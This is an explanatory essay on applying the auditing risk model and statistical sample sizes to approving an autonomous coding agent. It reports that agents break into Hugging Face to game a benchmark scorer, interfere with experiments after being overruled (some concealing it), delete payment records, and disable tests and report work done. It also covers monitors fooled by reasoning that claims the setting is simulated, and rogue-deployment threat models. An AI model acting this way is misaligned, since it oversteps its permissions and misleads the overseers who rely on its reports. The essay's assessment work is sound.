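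In a much larger incident in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the incident from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark that required each one to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30–40% of these tasks are impossible. The agents should have been isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack. METR concluded that their main goal was to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could get passing scores on tasks they couldn't do. They recognised that the attack was out of scope but joined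 anyway.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend for release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, but with its cyber filters off. The 1,200 agents were a small percentage of those launched. Yet of 533 agents already in contact with one another around the time the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. So the same agent may be far more dangerous in a group than alone, which is a good reason for the booking company's limit of one copy that can't start others. The investigation didn't cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so it provides little evidence about control risk. METR's three investigators also had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts.

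*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) used simulated workplaces, which are closer to ordinary employment than hacking exercises are. In one scenario, an agent at a fictional AI laboratory has objected to an experiment, and its managers have decided to go ahead. Each of 12 models went through this scenario 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and concealed what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 concealed an intervention once, and the other ten models never did in a combined 200 runs. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of its 20 runs, but told the team each time.

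Another scenario tested the opposite failing, where an agent is too obedient and commits a serious fault by doing exactly what a user asks. In one run, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder send investors a misleading notice and then removed the record of a $35,000 payment to him. It refused, however, to rewrite board minutes to show that the board had approved the payment.

None of these simulations shows how often such failures would occur in deployment. The researchers deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the laboratory scenario while trying it on particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. No failures in 20 runs is also weak evidence, since it is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, even in that one scenario. METR put little weight on synthetic demonstrations of this sort in its assessment of AI companies. By contrast, the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*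 tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and confirmed no instance of it.

### What carries over to ordinary work

AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its own incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack. This is plausible for the booking company's agent, which fixes bugs with its developer's filters switched on. But Anthropic admits that its testing before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, so its prediction deserves only moderate confidence.

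The circumstances that led the agents to overstep are more ordinary than the hacking itself. In the AISI and Hugging Face cases, agents had tasks that were very hard, or that they took to be impossible, and an unapproved route was available. METR found more generally that agents in AI companies routinely deceived or overreached to complete hard tasks or appear to complete them. Maintenance work includes tasks like this. The cause of a bug may lie in the payment code, which the booking agent isn't supposed to touch, or a test may keep failing for reasons unrelated to the agent's fix. The agent might well switch off the test and report that the job is done, which the company counts as a serious fault, though it is unlikely to attack strangers.

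The incidents should therefore raise the assessor's estimate for faults that involve cutting corners. They provide almost no evidence about honest mistakes, such as a database update that garbles dates, and those may well be more common. She needs the company's own records to estimate those.

### No credit for untested safeguards

Auditors assessing a company's controls first ask whether a control would work if people followed it, and whether the company has put it in place. A rule that two managers must sign every large payment passes the first test if the second manager sees the invoice and is free to refuse. To rely on the control, auditors also need evidence that it operated throughout the period. They might take a sample of payments and repeat the managers' checks, because a signature alone is little evidence that a manager checked the payment.

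SAS 145, an American auditing standard from 2021, requires an auditor who doesn't plan to test whether controls operate effectively to set control risk at the maximum, so the overall risk of a material misstatement is the same as the inherent risk. Even an impressive description of the controls doesn't justify a lower figure. Someone applying this rule to an agent would set control risk at 1 until somebody had tested the safeguards.

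| Safeguard | Is the design sound? | Evidence that it operates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human approval | The reviewer sees the whole change and has the time and authority to refuse it | Results from bad changes planted in the ordinary queue |
| Permission limits | The agent's credentials exclude everything outside the written step | Failed attempts to reach forbidden systems from the agent's own account |
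| Automated review | The reviewer reads every change before deployment and can block it | Results from planted faults, plus logs showing that it never skipped a change |

The booking company wants to remove **human approval**, but this safeguard is still worth testing because it is the baseline for comparison. At 10,000 changes a year, the reviewers handle about 40 per working day, which would take nearly seven hours at ten minutes each. They approved 97% of the changes last year, which could mean that the agent is excellent or that the reviewers are tired. The company can find out which by planting bad changes, provided the reviewers don't know which days they arrive.

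The AISI incident shows that human review can work, since a person refused the malicious code. But AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The reviewer in that incident was also judging a stranger's contribution. Someone approving the fortieth change of the day from a familiar and usually competent agent has less reason to be suspicious.

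**Permission limits** are comparatively easy to test, but an organisation can easily assume they work without checking. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. An assessor who had read only the instructions would have recorded a safeguard that didn't exist. OpenAI's agents were similarly supposed to be isolated from one another. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how UK AISI, after its own incident, paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring. Because a configuration error can appear at any time, the booking company should repeat its permission tests after every change to the agent's accounts or network.

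**Automated review** is the main replacement for the human reviewer, so its miss rate matters most. Anthropic has published how several of its safeguards would have handled the three incidents it studied in depth. The cyber filters shipped with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. A newer monitor, which reads an agent's reasoning after the event, would have caught two and missed the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considers the most worrying. Three incidents are far too few to estimate a miss rate, since one miss in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

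METR had a similar experience with automated review during the Hugging Face inquiry. It used AI agents to search the transcripts for signs that an agent had falsified part of its own record. The search flagged 96 transcripts but missed several cases that the investigators later came across. They couldn't calculate a miss rate because nobody knew the total number of cases. Testers can calculate one if they plant a known number of faults.

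### A test with 59 planted faults

Suppose the booking company's automated reviewer is a second AI model that reads every change and can block it. Someone who doesn't run the reviewer prepares 59 changes, each with a serious fault, and mixes them in with the ordinary changes. A final barrier keeps the faulty changes from reaching customers even if the reviewer misses them. The reviewer blocks all 59.

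If it really missed 5% of such faults, it would stop any one of them with probability 0.95, and all of them with probability

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485

A reviewer with a miss rate of 5% would stop all 59 faults less than 5% of the time, and a worse reviewer would do so even more rarely. A perfect score therefore supports a miss rate below 5% at 95% confidence. With 58 faults, the probability of a perfect score would be 0.051, which is slightly too high, so 59 is the smallest number that works. The result doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the miss rate is below 5%, since that would also depend on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test. If the reviewer stopped only 58 of the 59 faults, the company could claim only a miss rate below about 8% at the same confidence.

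The calculation holds only if the planted faults resemble the ones the agent will commit. If 40 of the 59 are versions of the same coding mistake, the test contains only about 20 different faults, and catching all 20 supports only the claim that the miss rate is below 14%. Past incidents and the worst changes that human reviewers have rejected are good sources of faults to plant. Some planted faults should involve corner-cutting, such as a change that fixes a bug and quietly disables a test. Even a varied set is incomplete, because people can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of.

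A reviewer that blocked every change would also stop all 59 faults, so the tester has to record how many sound changes the reviewer blocks. If it blocks a third of them, staff will soon be overriding it many times a day and approving changes out of habit again.

A low miss rate doesn't guarantee a low control risk. A reviewer that misses 1 fault in 20 keeps the agent within its limit only if the agent on its own makes serious faults in at most 1 of every 50 changes.

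### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assesses the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, and the companies' safeguards. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored them. The report examines the risk of a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

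METR grouped its evidence under means, motive and opportunity. Means covers the harmful actions agents could take, and motive covers whether they might attempt them. Together these correspond roughly to inherent risk. Opportunity covers whether an attempt could succeed given the company's safeguards, which is close to control risk.

- **Means.** Agents were capable engineers but weaker at stealth and at anticipating an adversary.
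- **Motive.** They often overreached or deceived to finish hard tasks. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.
- **Opportunity.** Monitoring caught many real instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied and it could fail. A METR researcher who played the part of a misbehaving agent inside Anthropic defeated existing monitors with modest effort. METR still judged that this would be very hard for the models of the time, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

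METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against the company's efforts to find it and shut it down. It expected a highly robust rogue deployment to become more plausible within months. The assessment covers February and March 2026, so it may not hold for the models a company can buy now.

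This procedure was more demanding than reading a vendor's documents and included an attempt to defeat a safeguard, but it was less independent than a statutory audit. Any company could have withdrawn silently before agreeing to the use of its non-public information, and could redact that information. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

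It also gave its conclusions in words, without assigning percentages to the three headings or multiplying them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the developer's assessment of its own models, similarly treats the chance that a model has a dangerous tendency and the chance that safeguards would contain it as separate claims, and rates them with phrases such as "somewhat unlikely". For a rare event with no track record, words may be more honest than numbers. Numbers are more useful to the booking company, which has a fault it can count and thousands of changes a year, as long as everyone remembers where the numbers came from.

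### Values for the booking company

Last year the company's reviewers rejected 300 of the agent's 10,000 changes. They rarely noted how much damage a rejected change would have done. Without review, the agent would have been exactly at the limit of 1 serious fault per 1,000 changes if 10 of the 300 would have caused serious faults, and at ten times the limit if 100 would have. Someone should reread the rejected changes to narrow this range, but nobody can be certain how much damage a change that never ran would have done. The reviewers will also have let some bad changes through.

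The assessor combines this with the wider evidence that agents cut corners on hard tasks. She has tested the permission limits and found that they work, so she counts them when judging what the agent can reach. The 59 planted faults support a miss rate below 5% for the automated reviewer, but she assumes 10% because real faults will include kinds that nobody planted. At a 10% miss rate, the reviewer keeps the agent within the limit as long as the unguarded rate is no higher than 1 in 100.

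| Serious faults by the unguarded agent | Her estimate of the chance | With a reviewer that misses 1 fault in 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No more than 1 in 1,000 changes | 20% | Within the limit |
| Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 | 40% | Within the limit |
| More than 1 in 100 | 40% | Over the limit |

Inherent risk is the chance that the agent exceeds the tolerable rate without safeguards, which is 40% + 40%, or 80%. Control risk is the chance that the reviewer fails to bring it back under that rate in those cases, which is 40% out of 80%, or 50%. Multiplying the two gives a 40% chance that the agent and its safeguards together exceed the tolerable rate, before the assessor has tested the whole arrangement.

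Both values are judgments, because there is no table of comparable agents to take them from. A colleague with the same evidence might reasonably choose 0.6 or 0.9 for inherent risk, and control risk is at least as sensitive to the assessor's assumptions. If she trusted the planted faults fully and used a 5% miss rate, the reviewer could handle an unguarded rate of up to 1 in 50. If she also thought that half of the cases in the bottom row fell below that rate, control risk would drop from 0.5 to 0.25. If the reviewer had not been tested at all, control risk would be 1. She should write her reasons next to each value so that someone who disagrees can see which assumption to challenge.

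## How many tests are enough

The assessor estimates a 40% chance that the booking company's agent, with its safeguards in place, exceeds the limit of one serious fault per 1,000 changes. The company will accept an audit risk of 5%, which is the chance that the agent is over the limit and she approves it anyway. Her own tests have to reduce the risk from 40% to 5%, and she can use the audit risk model to work out how many she needs.

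### Calculating the number of trials

She starts with the detection risk she can allow:

DR = AR ÷ (IR × CR) = 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125

If the agent is over the limit, her tests may fail to expose it at most one time in eight.

Each trial is one complete change, which the agent writes and the automated reviewer passes or blocks without human help. If the reviewer passes the change, a person examines it before it reaches any customer. The trial fails only if the passed change has a serious fault, so a fault that the reviewer blocks doesn't count.

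Suppose that serious faults get through independently, with the same probability p for each change. The chance of n trials in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent right at the limit should manage this no more often than the detection risk allows, so she sets (1 − p)ⁿ equal to DR and takes logarithms:

n = ln(DR) ÷ ln(1 − p) = ln(0.125) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,078.4

She therefore needs 2,079 fault-free trials. An agent further over the limit would pass less than one time in eight. The 59 planted faults for the automated reviewer came from the same calculation with a much larger p.

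The agent makes 2,079 changes in about eleven weeks. Examining each one for ten minutes would take about 350 hours, and deciding whether a change would have caused serious harm may well take longer than ten minutes.

If the assessor gave no credit for the safeguards or for the agent's past record, she would set both inherent risk and control risk to 1. The detection risk would then be 5%, and she would need 2,995 trials. Estimating those two risks has therefore saved her 916 trials, or less than five weeks of the agent's output. A colleague who chose 0.6 for inherent risk and 0.25 for control risk would ask for 1,099 trials, and one who chose 0.9 and 1 would ask for 2,889. Because the estimates are judgments and the saving is modest, a company that can run all 2,995 trials probably should. Safeguards are still worth working on because, unlike extra trials, they can make the agent safer.

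### When a trial fails

An assessor who finds one serious fault needs more clean trials to reach the same detection risk. If each trial has probability p of a serious fault, the chance of seeing at most one in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. She needs an n large enough to bring this chance down to the risk she can accept.

| Serious faults found | Trials needed, detection risk 12.5% | Trials needed, detection risk 5% |
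| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2,079 | 2,995 |
| 1 | about 3,610 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | about 5,000 | about 6,290 |

The plan that allows no faults needs the fewest trials, but it rejects many good agents. An agent that commits serious faults at half the tolerable rate has only a 35% chance of completing 2,079 trials without one. Even an agent with a tenth of the tolerable rate would fail about one time in five. If the assessor runs about 3,610 trials and allows one fault, the second agent passes 95% of the time, and an agent right at the limit still passes only one time in eight. A company that expects its agent to be good but not perfect may find that the longer test costs less than a wrong rejection.

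The tester has to choose the number of trials and the number of faults allowed before she starts. Suppose she runs 2,079 trials intending to allow no faults, finds one, and then continues to 3,610 as though she had planned to allow one all along. An agent whose fault rate is exactly at the acceptable limit then has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 12.5% to about 18%.

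The developers may prefer to fix whatever caused the fault and carry on counting. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this is unsafe for critical software because a repair can introduce a worse fault. The only way they see to rule that out is to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure. The count therefore starts again after a repair, because the repaired agent is a different agent.

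### How the limit drives the cost

The number of trials depends on the tolerable rate far more than on the confidence wanted.

| Tolerable rate | Detection risk 12.5% | Detection risk 5% | Detection risk 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 207 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,079 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20,794 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.08 million | 3.00 million | 4.61 million |

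When the tolerable rate p is small, the number of trials n is very nearly −ln(DR) ÷ p, where DR is the detection risk. Cutting the detection risk from 5% to 1% therefore requires about 50% more trials, while dividing the tolerable rate by ten requires about ten times as many. At a detection risk of 5%, n is roughly 3 divided by the tolerable rate.

At a limit of 1 in a million, the company would need about 3 million fault-free trials, or 300 years of this agent's work. Limits this low come up when a single fault could do enormous damage. Accepting less confidence hardly helps, since even a detection risk of 50% would require nearly 700,000 trials.

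Engineers met this problem decades ago in aircraft and other systems where a software failure can kill. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. A tester running 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

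Butler and Finelli found an exception: a system that receives one input a month, and that a tester can run in a tenth of a second per input, would need only about 16 days of testing. This is encouraging for AI agents, because a company can run many copies at once on a duplicate of its software instead of waiting 300 years. But they also point out that someone has to check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. At ten minutes each, checking 3 million changes would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 people working for a year. The company could have another AI model do the checking, but it would then have to find out how often that model misses a serious fault.

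Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit in a different way. They considered an observer who has no prior opinion about a program and sees it run for a period t₀ without failing. They calculated that, for her, the chance of it running for a further period t without failing is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). She should therefore give even odds that it will run as long again, so she would need to watch it for a billion hours to give even odds on the next billion. By the same formula, if the booking company's agent makes 2,079 changes without a serious fault, the chance that the next 10,000 are all free of serious faults is only 17%. The company can accept that because it has budgeted for 10 serious faults a year, but a company that couldn't survive one would learn very little from the same test.

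Debugging brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command-and-control system whose developers repaired faults as testing revealed them. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that often cause failures tend to show up early, and those that remain rarely cause them. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

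The best-known calculation of this kind, in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), applies the same formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. If the cars did cause deaths at about the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

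Kalra and Paddock expected acceptable rates of less serious events to be much easier to demonstrate. If the cars performed perfectly, a few million miles would be enough for injuries and crashes. The later record fits this. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports that its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury than human drivers would have had (841 fewer), and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or worse (55 fewer). The second result implies about 3 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo gathered this evidence by running a service, so somebody had to decide that the cars were safe enough to start before most of the evidence existed.

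Safety standards recognise the limit too, though not always consistently. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that one part of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at the most demanding safety level, while another part accepts that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### The chance that an approved agent is bad

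After 2,079 clean trials, a manager may mistake the 5% audit risk for the chance that the agent he has just approved is over the limit. The true chance is higher. This mistake underlies Leslie's objection to the audit risk model.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), which also uses self-driving cars as its example, separates two meanings of confidence. Classical confidence limits how often a bad system would pass the test. The manager wants to know how likely a system is to be bad given that it passed. That probability also depends on what he believed before the test.

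The company's own figures are enough for a first estimate. Of 1,000 agents like this one, 400 would be over the limit, and the assessor would approve 50 of those. Even if she also approves all 600 sound agents, the bad ones make up

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.60) = 0.05 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 7.7%

This figure is a minimum if one in eight bad agents passes, because some sound agents will fail. If only half the sound agents passed, 14% of the approved agents would be bad. The share would be lower if the bad agents were far over the limit, because hardly any of them would pass, but the assessor has little basis for assuming that before testing.

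The remedy is simple. She can set the detection risk from the chance she wants to end up with. If every sound agent passes, a 5% chance that an approved agent is bad requires

DR = (0.05 × 0.60) ÷ (0.95 × 0.40) ≈ 0.079

and this takes 2,538 trials instead of 2,079.

She could improve on the assumption that every sound agent passes, but she would then need a view on how good the sound agents are. A full Bayesian calculation requires a complete prior, meaning a probability, set before the test, for every possible fault rate, and nobody can honestly supply one. If she uses a convenient mathematical curve instead, she adds beliefs she doesn't hold, and those beliefs can determine the result when the data contain few or no failures.

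*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a way round this called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the few beliefs she can defend, then takes the least favourable result across all the priors that fit them. Zhao and colleagues show that, for a single stated belief, the worst prior puts all the probability on two failure rates.

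The booking company's assessor has already stated her beliefs about the agent's fault rate without a reviewer. Adding a reviewer that misses one fault in ten cuts each possible rate to a tenth. In the worst case, every sound agent is then as close to the limit as her beliefs allow, where it is least likely to pass, and every bad agent is just over the limit, where it is most likely to pass.

| Fault rate with the reviewer | Belief before the test | Worst-case rate | Chance of 2,079 clean trials | Belief × chance |
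| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No more than 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 1 in 10,000 | 81% | 16.2% |
| Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 | 40% | 1 in 1,000 | 12.5% | 5.0% |
| More than 1 in 1,000 | 40% | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 12.5% | 5.0% |

The last column adds up to 26.2%, and the bad agents account for 5.0 percentage points of that, or 19% of the total. So given her stated beliefs, the chance that she has approved an agent over the limit could be as high as 19%. She would need 3,980 clean trials to get the worst case down to 5%.

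This is deliberately pessimistic, and she may think it unlikely that every bad agent is just over the limit. If so, she can say why, add that belief to her list and recalculate. She therefore has to justify each belief that lowers the number of tests required. She also needs some reason, before testing, to think the agent may be much better than the limit. If she could say only that there was a 60% chance of the agent being within the limit, the worst case would put the sound agents exactly at the limit and the bad ones just above it. No test can tell those apart, so she would still be only 60% confident after any number of clean trials.

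This is even more true of very strict limits. Littlewood and Strigini give the case of an observer who wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours and is prepared to test it for a thousand. She essentially has to believe that the program will last that long before she starts testing. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a car's developers could justify such a belief with a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. A large language model is much harder to verify this way. Choosing a prior that looks pessimistic can't replace that verification. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) points out that whether a prior is conservative depends on the observations, the statistical model and the claim, and so gives no prior that is safe for every purpose.

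### Blind tests

The calculations so far deal with sampling risk, the chance that the assessor's trials happen not to include a serious fault. She may also fail to recognise a fault that does appear, or draw all her trials from a setting where it can't occur. Auditors call this nonsampling risk. An example is an auditor who looks for unrecorded debts by writing to customers already on the books. Running more trials reduces sampling risk but not nonsampling risk.

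If b is the chance that the test is blind to whatever puts the agent over the limit, and s is the sampling risk, then

DR = b + (1 − b) × s

Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that her test cannot detect the failure at all. With 2,079 trials, her detection risk is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.125, or about 21%. She can bring the risk back to 12.5% by running 3,582 trials. If she thinks the chance that the test cannot detect the failure is 12.5% or more, no number of trials will bring the risk down to 12.5%.

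A large sample can still miss incidents if it leaves out some of the relevant runs, as happened when Anthropic searched for past incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents. That is a huge sample by the standards of the sample-size formula. But Anthropic had relied on AI agents for the search, and they missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January, which a more careful rereading of the original 141,006 runs wouldn't have found.

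The company then ran a much broader search of about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that matched. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The 481 million transcripts don't justify the formula's conclusion, at 95% confidence, that further incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 160 million transcripts, for two reasons. Many of the transcripts came from work where an incident of this kind was impossible or very unlikely, so they weren't really trials. And the first stage filtered out about 472 million of them, so the result is only as reliable as that filter. The scan did find the four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it works. But four successes out of four are compatible with a miss rate of up to 53%, and all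 four incidents came from exercises built by the same outside partner, so other kinds of incident might look quite different. The second scan is far better evidence than the first, mainly because it covered many more kinds of record.

A test can also miss problems because of what the checker reads. The Anthropic monitor that would have missed the Mythos 5 incident flagged about 1% of the actions in it. Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated the activity as permitted. When the researchers removed the reasoning so that the monitor saw only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. Running the original monitor on ten times as many transcripts would have helped much less than removing the reasoning.

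Sometimes the record is missing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use turned off the filters' blocking and logging on platforms where contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. This lasted from May 2025 until April 2026 and affected about 133 million exchanges. Someone who counted the flagged exchanges in the logs would have found none and might have been reassured.

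Partial blindness is easier to handle. If the people who examine the booking agent's changes recognise a serious fault only nine times in ten, the rate they observe is 0.9p, and the assessor needs 2,310 trials instead of 2,079. If they recognise half, she needs 4,158. She can measure how often they recognise faults as she did for the automated reviewer, by planting faults among the changes they examine. Planted faults never cover every kind, so some chance of blindness always remains, and she should estimate it, even if only roughly.

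### Trials that fail together

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Anthropic's first three incidents came from six runs, four of which attacked the same company in the same exercise. Counting these as six separate failures would overstate how many different situations lead to trouble. Treating correlated successes as independent is more dangerous, because it makes an agent look better tested than it is. In its follow-up experiments, Anthropic noted that drawing more samples from the same points in a transcript would add very little precision because the samples were so highly correlated.

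For the booking company, the most likely source of correlated results is routine work. Suppose the agent updates the same component in ten parts of the software, and the ten updates succeed or fail together. If all its work came in batches like this, 2,079 changes would amount to only about 208 independent trials. A test with no failures would then support a limit of 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 1,000. The assessor should count each batch as one trial, or draw her sample so that it rarely includes two changes from the same batch.

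An assessor usually won't know how strongly test results depend on one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to cases where the assessor only suspects that failures cluster. It models software in which one failure makes another more likely on the next run. Failures then come in bursts separated by long quiet stretches, and a clean test may have fallen within one of those stretches.

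In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, the assessor starts out 75% confident that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 uses, and wants to claim that it fails no more than once in 10,000. As clean tests accumulate, her confidence in the claim rises, peaks and then falls, because a very long run without failures starts to look suspicious. Salako and Zhao suggest that the test cases may have been unusually easy, or that the checker may have been missing failures. If the system might have no faults at all, her confidence levels off instead of falling. Even so, an assessor who is 70% sure that the system is fault-free, and gives a 10% chance to clustering, can never get above 87.5% confidence. Few people would put the chance that an AI agent is fault-free close to 70%.

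These are worst-case results for an assessor who learns nothing except the outcomes. In practice, if a run seems suspiciously free of failures, she can plant faults to check that her examiners would catch them, or try harder tasks. Salako and Zhao find that in some circumstances a few failures leave an assessor more confident than none, because failures followed by long successful runs are evidence against the explanations that would make a run without failures suspicious.

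### Trials that resemble real work

The trials also have to match the work the agent will do once nobody is approving it. Littlewood and Strigini say that any prediction from testing requires test cases that are statistically representative of real use, and that a program that is reliable for one user may not be for another.

Anthropic's tests before release included many cybersecurity exercises but failed to include any that both gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no permitted solution. Claude encountered that combination by accident, and running thousands more exercises like the existing ones wouldn't have covered it.

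Building the missing situation in a simulator afterwards helps only partly. In Anthropic's recreation of the worst incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they had correctly concluded that the setting was fake, so it is hard to know whether they would have behaved better in a real one. An automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Results like these help find what can go wrong, but they can't be counted as trials in the formula because nobody knows how often such situations arise in ordinary work.

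The booking company has an easier task, since it can use its real queue of changes. The agent and the reviewer handle each change as they would after the agent is given more autonomy, and a person examines the outcome just before release. That person must not help the agent or send a change back for another try, because the trial would then measure the old arrangement. The agent should get no sign that a change is part of a test.

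Even a sample from the real queue represents only the weeks in which she takes it. Eleven weeks in spring would miss the summer peak, the new year, and the annual update to tax rates. She could spread the trials over a longer period, or have the agent redo some past changes from the missing seasons on a copy of the software. She should also sample hard tasks more heavily, because agents tend to cut corners on them. If hard tasks make up 2% of the year's work, 2,079 trials will include only about 42. Even if the agent makes no serious faults on those 42, its true rate of serious faults on hard tasks could be as high as 1 in 15, at 95% confidence. She should report the result for hard tasks separately, so that two thousand easy successes don't hide it.

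Some faults also take time to appear. A change that corrupts next February's bookings will look fine on the day of release. The assessor can reduce this risk by running each change against simulated future dates and waiting a few weeks before counting a trial as clean.

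## When the three risks share a cause

Test results can look stronger than they are when an agent's changes succeed or fail in batches. Safeguards can also fail together. If the same fact can lead the agent into a fault, keep the automated reviewer from noticing the fault and hide it from the assessor's test, the booking company has far less protection than it would if the three failed independently at the same rates.

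### What multiplying takes for granted

Suppose a harmful action has to get past three barriers, and each barrier fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose there is also a 2% chance of a single fact, such as a server with the wrong settings, that defeats all three at once. The rest of the time they fail independently, as before. The chance that all three fail is then

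0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021, or 2.1%

This is 21 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the common cause. That affects which improvements are worth paying for:

| Improvement | Chance that every barrier fails |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.10% |
| Halve each barrier's own failure rate, to 5% | 2.01% |
| Add a fourth barrier that the common cause also defeats | 2.01% |
| Halve the chance of the common cause, to 1% | 1.10% |
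| Add a fourth barrier that the common cause doesn't affect | 0.21% |

Testing the barriers one at a time won't reveal that they fail together. Each would fail in about 12% of its tests, and a tester who multiplied the three rates would estimate a 0.16% chance of all three failing. To discover the problem, she would have to test them together many times or work out in advance what they have in common.

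The chance that three things all happen is always the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given the other two, even if the three aren't independent. Independence lets someone use a failure rate measured across all cases in place of the rate in cases where the earlier failures have happened.

The booking company's assessor got the first multiplication right. She estimated control risk only for cases where the unguarded agent would exceed the limit, so her 40% chance of a bad agent doesn't assume that the first two risks are independent. Her detection risk of 12.5% is more doubtful. It has to hold for cases where the agent makes too many serious faults and the reviewer fails to stop enough of them, and those cases are likely to involve faults that are hard to see.

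Suppose that in a quarter of those cases the people who examine the trials can't recognise the fault either. With 2,079 trials, the detection risk is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.125, or about 34%, and audit risk is 0.4 × 0.34, or about 14%, compared with the company's target of 5%. More trials could never bring audit risk below 0.4 × 0.25, or 10%, because the examiners would still miss the fault in that quarter of cases.

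Auditors have argued about this for decades. In a 1983 survey of analytical approaches to audit risk, Barry Cushing and James Loebbecke objected that the model treats its components as independent when they aren't. A careless finance department is likely to make more errors and run its controls badly, so the two risks rise together. One risk can also fall as the other rises, since a company that knows its cash is easy to steal will often guard it better.

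In 1993, William Waller examined assessments from real audits and found little association between the inherent risk and the control risk that auditors recorded. The underlying risks may still be related, since opposing effects may have cancelled out or the auditors may have assessed each risk without considering the other. With agents, the bigger worry is that the two risks rise together, because the tasks on which an agent is more likely to commit a fault are often hard for a reviewer to judge.

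### Looking for common causes

The booking company can look for common causes by listing what each safeguard depends on and marking anything that appears more than once.

| Shared fact | What fails together | A way to separate them |
| --- | --- | --- |
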